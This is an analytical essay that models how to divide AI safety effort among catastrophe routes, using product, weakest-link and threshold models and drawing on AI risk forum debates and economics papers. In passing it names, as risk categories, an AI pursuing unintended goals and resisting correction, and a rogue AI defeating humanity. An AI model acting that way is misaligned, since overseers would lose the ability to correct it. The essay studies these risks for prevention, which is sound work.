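# Allocating AI safety effort across catastrophe routes when returns are convex or have thresholds

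## Catastrophe routes, effort and the case for spreading it evenly

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. People in the field worry about several different kinds of disaster. An AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist correction. A terrorist group might use a model to design a pathogen. A small faction might use AI to take over a country. Money, skilled people and computing time are limited, so somebody has to decide how to divide them among these risks.

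Whether to spread the effort depends largely on how much a small amount of work achieves. The obvious argument for spreading it is that if any one of these disasters is enough to ruin everything, perfect protection against one is worth little while there is no protection against another. Simple mathematical models can show when this argument fails.

No published paper appears to treat exactly this problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how an AI lab should split its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, but treats safety as a single item. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, by Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, comes closer. It derives the best way to divide resources among several risks when humanity must survive all of them, and finds that its 2,072 participants gave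 too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. The models that follow apply standard results on resource allocation, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates of real risks.

### The model

A *route* is a way AI could cause a catastrophe. If one route begins to unfold and nobody blocks it, a catastrophe follows, even if all the others are blocked. A funder, a government or the whole field divides a fixed budget B of effort among n routes, and x is the amount spent on a given route. Effort can be measured in dollars or researcher-years, as long as the unit is the same for every route.

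Each route has a *firing probability* q, which is the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody did anything about it. Its *blocking curve* F(x) is the chance that effort x stops the route, given that it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Zero effort never stops a route, so F(0) = 0.

A route can turn out harmless in two ways. Either it was never going to fire, which has probability 1 − q, or it was going to fire and the work stopped it, which has probability q × F(x). Adding them gives the *pass probability*:

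s(x) = 1 − q + qF(x)

If a route has a 40 percent chance of firing, and effort stops it half the time when it does, its pass probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Three quarters of that is luck, the 0.6 chance that the route never fires.

Humanity gets through only if every route passes. When the routes are independent (linked routes need a different treatment), the *survival probability* S is the product of the pass probabilities:

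S = s(x₁) × s(x₂) × … × s(xₙ)

Three routes at 0.8 each give S = 0.512. Each looks fairly safe, and together they amount to a coin toss.

When the outcome is the product of the routes' pass probabilities, improving any route helps. Under a *strict weakest link*, the outcome equals the lowest pass probability, so work on any other route is wasted. For example, if two routes have pass probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, raising the better one to 0.9 lifts the product from 0.40 to 0.45 but leaves the minimum at 0.5.

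The model also assumes that effort against one route doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful in practice. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post on how AI might go badly wrong, gives an example. Restricting frontier models to governments and trusted parties may help against some dangers, but concern about concentrated power is a reason to favor wide distribution and more transparency instead.

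What remains is the shape of the blocking curve. Three shapes matter most.

With *diminishing* returns (a concave curve), each unit of effort adds less than the one before. In proofreading, for example, the first read catches most of the typos and later reads catch few. With *convex* returns, each unit adds more than the one before. Each piece placed in a jigsaw puzzle makes the next one easier to find, because fewer candidates remain. With *threshold* returns, effort below some level T blocks nothing, and effort of T blocks the route completely. Similarly, a traveller with 39 dollars can't buy a 40-dollar train ticket.

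The table gives one curve of each kind. In all of them, an effort of 1 is certain to block the route, so the curves differ only at efforts below 1.

| Effort x | Diminishing: F = √x | Convex: F = x² | Threshold: T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Real curves may well mix these, with convex returns at first and diminishing returns later, which gives an S shape.

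### Why diminishing returns favour an even split

Suppose two routes both receive some effort, and the funder moves a sliver of it, ε, from route 2 to route 1. The pass probability of route 1 goes up by about s'(x₁) × ε, where s' is the slope of s. But S is a product, so what counts is the size of that rise relative to where the route already stood. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles S. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds an eighth. The move therefore changes S by a proportion of about

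ε × ( s'(x₁)/s(x₁) − s'(x₂)/s(x₂) )

The funder should make the move if the difference in the parentheses is positive, and the opposite move if it is negative. At an optimum the difference is therefore zero, so the proportional gain from one more unit, s'(x)/s(x), is equal across all the routes that receive effort. For a route that receives none, the proportional gain from the first unit must be no larger than this, or shifting some effort to it would help.

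Now let the returns diminish. As x grows, the slope s' falls and s itself rises, so the ratio s'/s falls for both reasons. If two identical routes get different amounts, the poorer one has the higher ratio, and shifting effort toward it raises S until the two are level. For n identical routes the best plan is B/n each, or *even allocation*. (Diminishing returns are more than this argument strictly needs; the general test is weaker.)

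Suppose two routes are both certain to cause catastrophe if left alone (q = 1), the budget is 1, and the square-root curve applies. The probability of survival is then √x₁ × √x₂. An even split gives 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.95 × 0.32 = 0.3. Putting everything on one route gives 1 × 0 = 0, because that route is certain to be blocked but the other is still certain to cause catastrophe.

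The proportional gain on this curve is 1/(2x). At a 0.9/0.1 split, it is about 0.56 on the favoured route and 5 on the neglected one, so the next unit of effort does nine times as much good on the neglected route. Moving effort between routes matters much less near an even split. A 0.6/0.4 split gives 0.49, almost the same as an even one. This is therefore a strong argument against neglecting a route, but a weak one against a funder leaning toward one.

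One of the two forces at work here is diminishing returns. *Longtermists should work on AI*, a post on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), accepts that dividing resources makes sense when causes are comparable or when each additional resource achieves less. But it rejects a spread across causes because it finds none comparable to AI. The case for spreading effort evenly across routes likewise assumes that the routes are identical.

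The other reason to split effort evenly is that the results are multiplied. If the two square-root curves described separate charity projects whose results add up, the even split would still be best, with a total of 1.41, but putting everything into one project would yield 1, a loss of less than a third. When the results are multiplied, putting everything into one project yields zero.

Multiplication alone can favor an even split. If returns are constant, F(x) = x, a funder who adds up results has no reason to prefer one split over another. With a product and q = 1, the even split gives 0.25, the 0.9/0.1 split gives 0.09, and concentration still gives zero. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents that carry out security tasks in several steps, proves the same arithmetic result. The designer divides a total risk allowance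 α among K steps, with αₖ going to step k, and the chance of completing all the steps without error is at least the product of the terms (1 − αₖ). Equal shares of α/K maximize that product. The proof covers only this guaranteed minimum, so an uneven split might do better in practice if some steps are much harder than others.

Ignoring a route does less harm when that route may never fire. With the same square-root curve and budget of 1, but only a 40 percent chance of each route firing, the even split gives a survival probability of 0.78, the 0.9/0.1 split gives 0.71, and putting everything on one route gives 0.6. The even split is still the best of these, but a funder who ignores one route loses about a quarter of the achievable survival probability, rather than all of it as when both routes are certain to fire.

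The best split can still give a poor result. With q = 1 and the same curve and budget, an even split gives 0.5 over two routes, 0.19 over three, and less than 0.02 over five. The budget is too small for any other division to do better.

### Where the picture comes from

The same multiplication appears in a well-known economics paper, Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which describes production as a series of tasks in which a mistake at any point can ruin the product. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's formula, expected output is proportional to the qualities of n tasks multiplied together, where a task's quality is the average share of the product's full value that survives it. Kremer writes q for this quality, which corresponds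 to the pass probability s here, not to the firing probability. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

Kremer wanted to explain wages and the gap between rich and poor countries, not how to divide a budget. The central result is that skilled workers end up together, because a firm with excellent people in every task but one gains the most from an excellent person in the last, and so bids the most for one. Kremer's discussion of bottlenecks applies more directly to allocating safety effort. If quality halves in two tasks, output falls by 75 percent, and so does the return on improving quality in any other task. Two routes neglected this badly would likewise cut the value of work on every other route by three quarters. Because that cut is the same for all the other routes, it gives no guidance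 on how to divide money among them, but it is a strong reason to fix the two neglected ones.

Kremer also remarks that one can treat a waiter as performing a single task with quality 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the bill) with quality of about 0.99 each. This choice doesn't affect output, but how routes are divided has a large effect on even allocation. If "misuse" and "loss of control" are the only two routes, each receives half of the budget. Splitting misuse into three routes while leaving loss of control as one raises the share of misuse to three quarters. Even allocation is therefore only as sensible as the list of routes, and it requires routes that are alike in q and F.

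*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) moves from matching workers to dividing a fixed resource. It models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others, so automating one task changes the return to automating the rest. This structure is very close to the present one, with a budget in place of time and routes in place of tasks.

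In the debate about AI risk, the same structure is usually used to argue for pessimism. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He argued that ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause it, while survival needs many things to go right at once. He was responding to readers who had assumed the reverse, that so confident a forecast must rest on a long chain of unlikely steps.

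Those things fall into three groups. The first concerns the state of the world. A workable plan for deploying AGI has to exist, a leading organisation has to know and accept it, and that organisation needs time, which probably means a lead of several years or unusually cautious rivals. The second is technical alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The third concerns the organisation itself. It needs a bureaucracy that can tell real solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure, staff who can spot warning signs, and a team that neither splits up nor leaks the technology.

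Each failure on such a list is roughly a route in the sense used here. If ten independent requirements each have an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival is 11 percent. Soares calls the list a toy model and does not multiply the chances together. Survival is more likely than that calculation implies, because some items can substitute for others and success on one is evidence of general competence.

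One commenter under the post made a different complaint, that Soares treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but never states this as a premise. In the model's terms, he sets q close to 1 without defending the number. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended it in the replies, mainly by arguing that human scientific ability is an evolutionary accident that machines should be able to surpass by a wide margin. The disagreement affects allocation as well as the forecast, because neglecting a single route does more harm the closer q is to 1.

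An older exchange on the EA Forum gives an extreme case of that point. In a special edition of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah had summarised a conversation with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who remarked that not many things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10 percent, since otherwise there would be no value left. Spencer Chapman found this odd and offered a thought experiment with ten "death stars". If each destroys 90 percent of whatever value remains, the first takes the future from 100 to 10, the second from 10 to 1, and the third from 1 to 0.1. The remaining value is a product with a pass probability of 0.1 per death star, so it shrinks each time but never reaches zero.

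A user called MichaelA then brought in the O-ring theory. Suppose, as a deliberately extreme assumption, that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each be certain to cause an existential catastrophe if nobody worked on them. Catastrophe is then *overdetermined*, so fixing only one or two of the three problems is worth nothing, while fixing all three is worth an astronomical amount. Each effort therefore looks useless when judged on its own. MichaelA concluded that each community should get on with its own problem.

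MichaelA had not worked through what happens when each risk is well short of certain, but the model shows that overdetermination arises when routes are very likely to fire. With three routes at q = 1, blocking none, one, two and then all three gives survival probabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. At q = 0.9 they are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which is Chapman's sequence in reverse. At q = 0.1 they are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so blocking a route raises the survival probability by 0.08 to 0.1, whether or not the others are blocked.

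### When one success can replace another

In Shah's summary, Christiano's optimism rests on several "saving throws", any one of which is enough to avoid doom: perhaps there is no real problem, perhaps a little effort copes with it, or perhaps people coordinate and refrain from building the dangerous system. This differs from Soares's picture, in which success is a product of many requirements that must all be met. The two pictures can be combined by treating the escapes as lowering the probability that a single route leads to catastrophe. But anyone who thinks the escapes matter more than the joint requirements has much less reason to fear a neglected item.

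Alex Lintz, who had discussed the list with Soares, published a model on the EA Forum that falls between the two. Its three pillars are technical alignment research, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that might deploy AGI. Lintz suggests imagining that victory takes 100 points, which could be split 33-33-34 or 90-5-5 across the pillars. An alignment method that is cheap, complete and easy to verify would leave little need for coordination, though developers would still have to adopt it.

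If those same shares were pass probabilities to be multiplied, 33-33-34 would give nearly 0.04 and 90-5-5 about 0.002. When points add, a funder should buy them wherever they are cheapest, and a heavy bet on one pillar can be reasonable. But Lintz thinks every pillar generally needs at least some minimal progress, and doubts that a strategy aimed at only one would be enough.

Much of the apparent disagreement here comes from confusing layers of defence with routes to catastrophe. Lintz's pillars are partly layers of defence against the same disaster, the deployment of an unaligned AGI, so one layer can compensate if another fails. With routes, as defined above, success on one can't compensate for failure on another. For example, a superb alignment method does nothing to stop a terrorist group with an obedient model. For routes, the product is the right starting point, and with diminishing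 returns it implies an even split.

But the square-root curve assumes that small efforts achieve a lot. On that curve, one percent of the effort needed to block a route for certain gives a one in ten chance of blocking it. Much safety work may not be like that. A treaty that half of the relevant countries sign may restrain nobody, and a half-built test for deception may catch no deceptive models. A funder who divides the budget evenly could then make a small effort on every route without reducing the risk from any of them. It is therefore unclear whether the case for spreading holds when small efforts achieve little.

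## Why convex returns alone do not defeat even allocation

When small efforts achieve little, large ones achieve a lot, and the results of different projects add up, all the money should go to one project. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and spending x on a project achieves F = x². Splitting the budget evenly between two projects gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while spending it all on one gives 1.

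*Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) proves the general version for an army divided among battlefields, where the aim is to maximize a sum with one term per battlefield. Suppose a plan sends troops to two battlefields but saturates neither. The commander could move some troops from the first to the second, or the same number from the second to the first. The original plan is the midpoint of these two alternatives, so if every term is strictly convex, at least one alternative gives a higher total. If the army is too small to saturate any battlefield, the best plan sends all of it to a single one.

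The benefits of working on separate catastrophe routes don't add up like this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names three things that must all last: human existence, sufficient civilizational capacity, and meaningful human agency. Permanent loss of any one counts as an existential catastrophe. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe could therefore be the minimum of the chances of avoiding it on each route, or their product. Under either rule, convex returns don't justify concentrating effort, at least as long as every route is certain to lead to catastrophe if it gets no effort.

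### When only the worst route counts

The strict weakest link, where the outcome is the lowest pass probability of any route, is the easier case. When a budget B is divided among n identical routes, the least-funded route gets at most B/n, so its pass probability is at most s(B/n). No plan can therefore beat s(B/n), and the even split reaches it.

The argument requires only that the routes are identical and that the blocking curve never falls as effort rises, so it holds for convex curves, thresholds and staircases, and for any firing probability. With F = x², q = 1 and a budget of 1 over two routes, the even split gives 0.25, a 0.6/0.4 split gives 0.16, and putting everything on one route gives 0. On a staircase, a slightly uneven split can match the even one if both amounts fall on the same step, but can't do better.

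The opposite extreme is a rule under which only the best result counts. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (Rao, 2026) considers a martial artist who divides practice time among several techniques. If effectiveness depends only on the strongest technique, the martial artist should spend all the time on one of them. This holds for every strictly increasing learning curve, including curves with diminishing returns. At both extremes, the combining rule alone determines the best allocation.

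The minimum describes independent routes poorly, though, because their pass probabilities multiply. It gives the right probability only when the routes' outcomes are so closely linked that whenever the safer route fails, the riskier one fails too.

### Convex returns under a product

Suppose every route is certain to fire if left alone (q = 1), and the blocking curve is F = x^a, where a higher exponent a means more convex returns. The survival probability is then

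S = x₁^a × x₂^a × … × xₙ^a = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^a

The exponent a ends up outside the parentheses, and the split that maximizes the product inside also maximizes any positive power of it. Equal shares maximize that product, as they do with constant returns, so even allocation is best for every positive a, including 2 and 10.

With a = 2, two routes and a budget of 1, the even split gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. A 0.9/0.1 split gives 0.81 × 0.01, or about 0.008, and putting everything on one route gives zero.

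On a convex curve, the better-funded route gains more from the next dollar, yet moving money to it can still lower the probability of survival. Suppose each route starts with 0.5. Moving 0.1 from the second route to the first raises the first's blocking probability from 0.25 to 0.36 and lowers the second's from 0.25 to 0.16. The gain of 0.11 is larger than the loss of 0.09, but survival depends on the proportional changes because the two probabilities are multiplied. The survival probability therefore falls from 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to 0.36 × 0.16 = 0.0576.

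*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* gives an example in which raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4 to 9 percent does more good than raising the chance of surviving another from 40 to 80 percent. The paper assumes linear returns, so someone who added the survival probabilities together would spend the whole budget on the risk where each dollar raises the chance of survival most.

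Convexity even increases the relative penalty for an uneven split. On the square-root curve, the even split does about 1.7 times as well as a 0.9/0.1 split. With a = 2 it does almost 8 times as well, and with a = 10 more than 27,000 times as well. (At a = 10 the even split itself leaves less than one chance in a million, so the funder has won a contest between terrible options.)

The same contrast between sums and products appears in cell biology. *A universal multi-turnpike principle for optimal allocation of translational resources* (2026) models how a cell might divide a budget between two messenger RNAs, the templates for making proteins. Maximizing the sum of the two production rates can mean giving everything to one messenger RNA, while maximizing their product means an equal split whenever the two have the same length.

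### The general test

Power curves are a convenient special case. For other curves, the trick is to take logarithms, which turn a product into a sum:

ln S = ln s(x₁) + ln s(x₂) + … + ln s(xₙ)

Maximizing S is the same as maximizing ln S, which is a sum of ln s terms, so curvature matters again, but now it is the curvature of ln s. A function is *log-concave* if its logarithm is concave and *log-convex* if its logarithm is convex. The logarithm of x^a is a × ln x, which is concave for every positive a because ln x is concave.

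If ln s is concave over the whole range from 0 to B, even allocation is optimal. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is never more than its value at the average input. The average effort is B/n however the funder divides the budget, so the average of the ln s terms can't exceed ln s(B/n), which the even split attains.

In the other direction, even allocation cannot be optimal if ln s is strictly convex at B/n. To see why, start from the even split and move a small amount ε from one route to another. The slopes cancel because the two routes start level, and the change in ln S is about ε² × (ln s)''(B/n). If this second derivative is positive, the move helps. Working it out gives the condition

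s''(x) × s(x) > s'(x)², at x = B/n

*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives the reverse of this inequality, with equality allowed, as the test for log-concavity. Ordinary convexity only requires s'' to be positive. The inequality here requires s'' to exceed (s')²/s, which is harder when the curve is steep.

The pass probability must rise faster than exponentially. An exponential curve multiplies the pass probability by the same factor with each unit of effort, so a faster-rising curve must multiply it by a factor that grows with each unit. The table compares three convex curves, each rising from 0.1 to 0.9, for two routes and a budget of two units.

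| Pass probability with 0, 1 and 2 units | Factor from first unit | Factor from second unit | Survival, one unit each | Survival, both units on one route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

In every row the second unit adds more than the first, so a funder who looked only at absolute gains would always concentrate. Concentrating is a mistake in the top row, makes no difference in the middle row, and is right in the bottom row.

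The middle row is the exponential case. If s = c × e^(kx), then S = cⁿ × e^(kB), which depends on the total budget and not on how the funder divides it. But an exponential curve can't start from zero. The 0.1 in the table comes from each route's 10 percent chance of never firing. With q = 1, the pass probability starts at zero, and any increase from zero is an infinite proportional improvement, so no curve can be log-convex over its whole range.

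The curve F(x) can still be log-convex over part of its range. To judge how often that happens, we can treat F(x) as the chance that the effort needed to block a route, which nobody knows in advance, is at most x. F is then a cumulative distribution function, and *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) catalogs the common ones. The uniform, normal, exponential, gamma, lognormal and Pareto functions are all log-concave. Any curve with diminishing returns is log-concave, and so are many curves with convex stretches. The only function in the paper's tables that is log-convex throughout is a mirror image of the Pareto, which can't describe an amount of effort because it is defined for numbers below −1.

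Their catalog also includes a curve that can defeat the even split with q = 1. The arc-sine distribution puts most of its weight near its two ends, so it would suit a route that is probably either easy or very hard to block. Suppose each of two such routes takes between 0 and 1 units of effort to block, and the funder has 1.8 units to allocate. Putting 0.9 into each route blocks each with probability 0.795, so the survival probability is 0.63. Putting 1 into one route is certain to block it, and the remaining 0.8 blocks the other with probability 0.705, which raises the survival probability to 0.705. The last 0.1 of effort on a route is unusually valuable because it covers the hardest cases.

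Even here, the better plan is to finish one route and nearly finish the other, not to abandon one. With a budget of 1, an even split gives 0.25, while putting everything into one route gives zero, as it does for every curve that starts at zero.

Neither half of the test covers the case where ln s is concave at B/n but convex somewhere else, as it can be on an S-shaped curve. Small departures from the even split then make things worse, but a large one might be an improvement. The only way to find out is to compare the candidate allocations.

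### How far one route can make up for another

A sum and a product are two members of a larger family of combining rules. For blocking probabilities F(x), the family is

U = (mean of F(x)^r)^(1/r)

where U is an overall score. The number r controls how far strong protection in one place can make up for weak protection in another. At r = 1, U is the ordinary average. As r approaches zero, U becomes the nth root of the product, which ranks every split the same way as the product itself. A very negative r brings U close to the minimum, and a very large one brings it close to the maximum. Economists say this family has constant elasticity of substitution, because a given r fixes how readily one input can replace another at every level of the inputs.

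Cornes and Hartley (2007) use a weighted version of the formula to combine people's contributions to a shared good in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*. When r is negative, they set the total to zero if anyone contributes nothing. When r is above 1, the formula is no longer concave in the contributions. They don't transform the contributions before combining them, which corresponds to F(x) = x, or a = 1.

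With F = x^a, each term F(x)^r becomes x^(ar), so for positive r the best split depends on ar. If ar is below 1, x^(ar) has diminishing returns and an even split is best. If ar is above 1, x^(ar) is convex and it is best to put the whole budget on one route. If ar equals 1, the terms add up to B however the funder divides the budget, so all splits tie.

Even allocation is best whenever r is zero or negative, whatever the value of a. When r is negative, the outer exponent 1/r is also negative, so maximizing U means minimizing the sum of the x^(ar) terms. These terms are convex because ar is negative, so equal shares minimize their sum. At r = 0 the rule is the product, which an even split also maximizes.

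For example, with a = 2, two routes and a budget of 1, an even split gives each route a blocking probability of 0.25, so it scores 0.25 under any kind of average.

| r | ar | Even split | Everything on one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 1 (average) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0 (root of the product) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Very negative (minimum) | Very negative | 0.25 | 0 |

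The returns are equally convex in every row, but concentration goes from nearly three times as good as the even split to worthless.

Rao derives the same dividing line for diminishing returns (a below 1) and r of at least 1. Rao uses a sum instead of the mean, which doesn't affect the ranking. Someone whose skill grows with the square root of practice should specialize if r is above 2, despite the diminishing returns. The proof depends only on the curvature of F(x)^r, so it also works for convex curves and for r between 0 and 1.

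The sudden jump between spreading and specializing is specific to power curves, on which a 1 percent increase in effort yields about the same percentage gain at any level of effort. Rao also considers the curve 1 − e^(−x), which rises almost linearly at first and then levels off. With r = 2, the most efficient amount of practice per skill is about 1.26 units. A learner with 5 units who plans to practice some skills equally and ignore the rest should therefore choose four skills.

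This makes the earlier distinction between routes and layers of defense more precise. Lintz's pillars, whose points add up, are close to r = 1, and convex returns on each pillar would strengthen the case for betting heavily on one. The rules of probability put independent routes at r = 0, so the funder can't choose a different value. When those routes are certain to fire, a power curve gives no reason to concentrate effort on one, however convex the curve is.

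### When no split helps

Convex returns do change the value of a larger budget. On the power curve with q = 1, the even split gives S = (B/n)^(an), so doubling the budget multiplies the survival probability by 2^(an), as long as no route already has all it can use. With two routes and a square-root curve (a = 1/2), increasing the budget from 1 to 2 raises the survival probability from 0.5 to 1. With a = 2, the same increase raises it from 0.0625 to 1, a factor of sixteen. A funder facing steeply convex returns might therefore do better to look for partners than to work on refining the split.

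A threshold is the extreme case of convex returns. Suppose there are five routes, each certain to cause a catastrophe unless it receives 10 units of effort, and the budget is 40. Spending 8 on each blocks none of them. Spending 10 on each of four leaves the fifth to cause the catastrophe. The probability of survival is zero under these and all other splits, because a budget below nT, where n is the number of routes and T is the threshold, always leaves at least one route unblocked.

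The contrast with adding is especially sharp in Rao's version with thresholds, where each mastered skill is worth one point. A learner who concentrates 40 units of practice masters four skills and scores four, while one who spreads the same practice evenly scores nothing.

Even allocation is still technically optimal in this case, and the threshold curve passes the log-concavity test if we count the logarithm of zero as minus infinity. But all plans tie for best here because they all fail, so the optimality of even allocation gives no reason to choose it over another plan.

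Only a larger budget or lower thresholds can help. Raising the budget from 40 to 49 units leaves the probability of survival at zero, while raising it to 50 makes survival certain. Research that reduced the effort needed to block each route from 10 units to 8 would also make survival certain, provided the research did not draw on the 40. This all assumes that every unblocked route is certain to lead to catastrophe. If one route might not, blocking the other four gives some chance of survival.

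## When blocking a few routes beats partial work on all of them

The plans no longer tie if each of the same five routes, which still need 10 units of effort each, has a one in ten chance of causing no catastrophe even when nobody works on it. With a budget of 40, a funder can block four routes, and humanity survives if the fifth turns out to be harmless, a one in ten chance. Spending 8 on each route still blocks nothing, so humanity survives only if all five turn out to be harmless, a one in 100,000 chance.

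When q is below 1, blocking a few routes completely can be worth more than partial work on all of them, because the routes a funder leaves unblocked might not cause a catastrophe. When q = 1, any unblocked route is certain to cause one.

### When the budget covers only some routes

Suppose the budget B is enough to block k of the n routes but no more. If the funder blocks k of them, the other n − k all have to turn out harmless, and each does so with probability 1 − q:

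S (block k) = (1 − q)^(n − k)

An even split gives each route B/n, which is below the threshold. It blocks nothing, so all n routes have to turn out harmless:

S (even split) = (1 − q)^n

Blocking k routes is therefore better by a factor of 1/(1 − q)^k. No plan can do better, because the budget is only enough to block k routes.

With a budget of 20 and a threshold of 10, the funder can block two of the five routes. If each route has a 20 percent chance of firing, blocking two gives a survival probability of 0.8³ = 0.512. The even split puts 4 units into each route, which is below the threshold and blocks none of them, so the survival probability is 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The table repeats the comparison for other firing probabilities.

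| Firing probability q | Block two routes | Even split | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.970 | 0.951 | 1.02 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.512 | 0.328 | 1.56 | 0.184 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 4 | 0.094 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.001 |

As q approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit while the difference shrinks to zero. The difference is largest when q is about 0.23. At lower values there is little risk to remove, and at higher values at least one of the three unblocked routes will probably lead to catastrophe anyway.

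*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how this affects motivation. It quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that, with prospects this bad, "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". Yudkowsky's remedy is to measure progress by the log odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of catastrophe. Blocking two routes raises the log odds six times as much at q = 0.9 as at q = 0.2, although it raises the probability of survival only about 1/186 as much.

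Whether survival is measured as a probability or in log odds makes no difference to how a funder should divide a fixed budget, because the same plan maximizes both. The choice matters when the funder is deciding whether to spend the money at all. For that decision I would use probability, because even a hundredfold increase in a near-zero chance of survival would save almost no one in expectation.

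A funder who doesn't know whether q is 0.2 or 0.9 can still choose between the two plans, because blocking two routes is better in both cases. But nearly all of the expected benefit comes from the case where q is 0.2.

### Why each further route is worth more

Under a threshold, each route costs the same to block, but blocking one does more good when more of the others are already blocked. The following results are for the five routes at q = 0.2. The last column assumes that the money needed to block one route could do as much good elsewhere as a 0.13 increase in survival probability.

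| Routes blocked | Survival probability | Gain from the latest route | Total gain minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.082 | −0.048 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.102 | −0.076 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.128 | −0.078 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.160 | −0.048 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.200 | +0.022 |

Blocking a route changes the outcome only if that route would have caused a catastrophe and no other unblocked route would have. For the first route, the chance of this is 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.082, since four other routes are still unblocked. When the funder blocks the fifth route, no others remain, so the chance is 0.2. Each gain is 1.25 times the one before, or 1/(1 − q) times when each route has probability q.

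A funder who evaluates the first route alone will reject it, because blocking it costs 0.13 and adds only 0.082. Blocking the second and third also adds less than it costs. But blocking all five adds 0.672 and costs 0.65, so the whole program is worth doing, while blocking only some of the routes is worse than doing nothing. MichaelA's example of overdetermined catastrophe is the extreme case, in which only blocking the last route adds anything.

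This changes the advice for a funder who can afford to block only two routes. If the money must go to safety work, blocking two routes is the best use of it. Spending it on something else, at the value assumed here, would be better unless someone else is going to block the other three. An even split across all five is the worst choice because it costs just as much and blocks none of them.

*Don’t die with dignity* defends working on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts will probably fail. Rising gains partly support this. At q = 0.9, blocking one route adds only 0.00009 to the survival probability if the other four remain open, but 0.9 if other people block all four. Even a 5 percent chance that they will do so raises the expected gain from blocking the one route to at least 0.045, which is 500 times the gain with the other four open.

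Several commenters objected that people don't know all their "outs", a term from card games for the draws that could still win a losing game. Similarly, a funder's list of routes may be incomplete. A missing route would multiply every plan's survival probability by the same factor, so blocking two routes would still beat the even split. But it could easily change whether the work is worth its cost. With an unlisted sixth route at q = 0.2, blocking the five known ones adds 0.538 to the survival probability instead of 0.672, which is less than the cost of 0.65.

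Health economists have found similar effects with competing causes of death. *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions* (1999) argues that the incentive to prevent one disease rises with the chance of surviving the others. A vaccination program can therefore prevent more deaths than its direct medical effect would, because it gives people more reason to fight other diseases. The paper discusses evidence from vaccination against neonatal tetanus.

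The size of the effect depends on the risks that remain. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that other risks of death lower the amount a person would pay to reduce a given one. This drop can be substantial when those risks are large and is negligible when they are small. The five-route model is similar. Blocking the fifth route is worth 4 percent more than blocking the first at q = 0.01, and 10,000 times as much at q = 0.9.

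### When catastrophes leave survivors

The opposite can happen when a catastrophe makes people poorer without ending everything. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models disasters that each destroy a fraction of society's consumption, and shows that averting one makes it harder to justify averting the next.

In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless society averts them, and each would halve future consumption. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and in the future. Welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one, and −4.73 if it averts both. The best plan is therefore to avert exactly one, even though averting each passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

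This is because a loss hurts more when people are already poor. If society averts the first catastrophe, people will be richer when the second arrives, so the second will do less harm. Paying to avert the first also leaves people with less to live on, so paying to avert the second would hurt more. In Martin and Pindyck's model, society would give up 40 percent of its consumption to avert one catastrophe if the other were still coming, but only 33 percent if it were the only threat.

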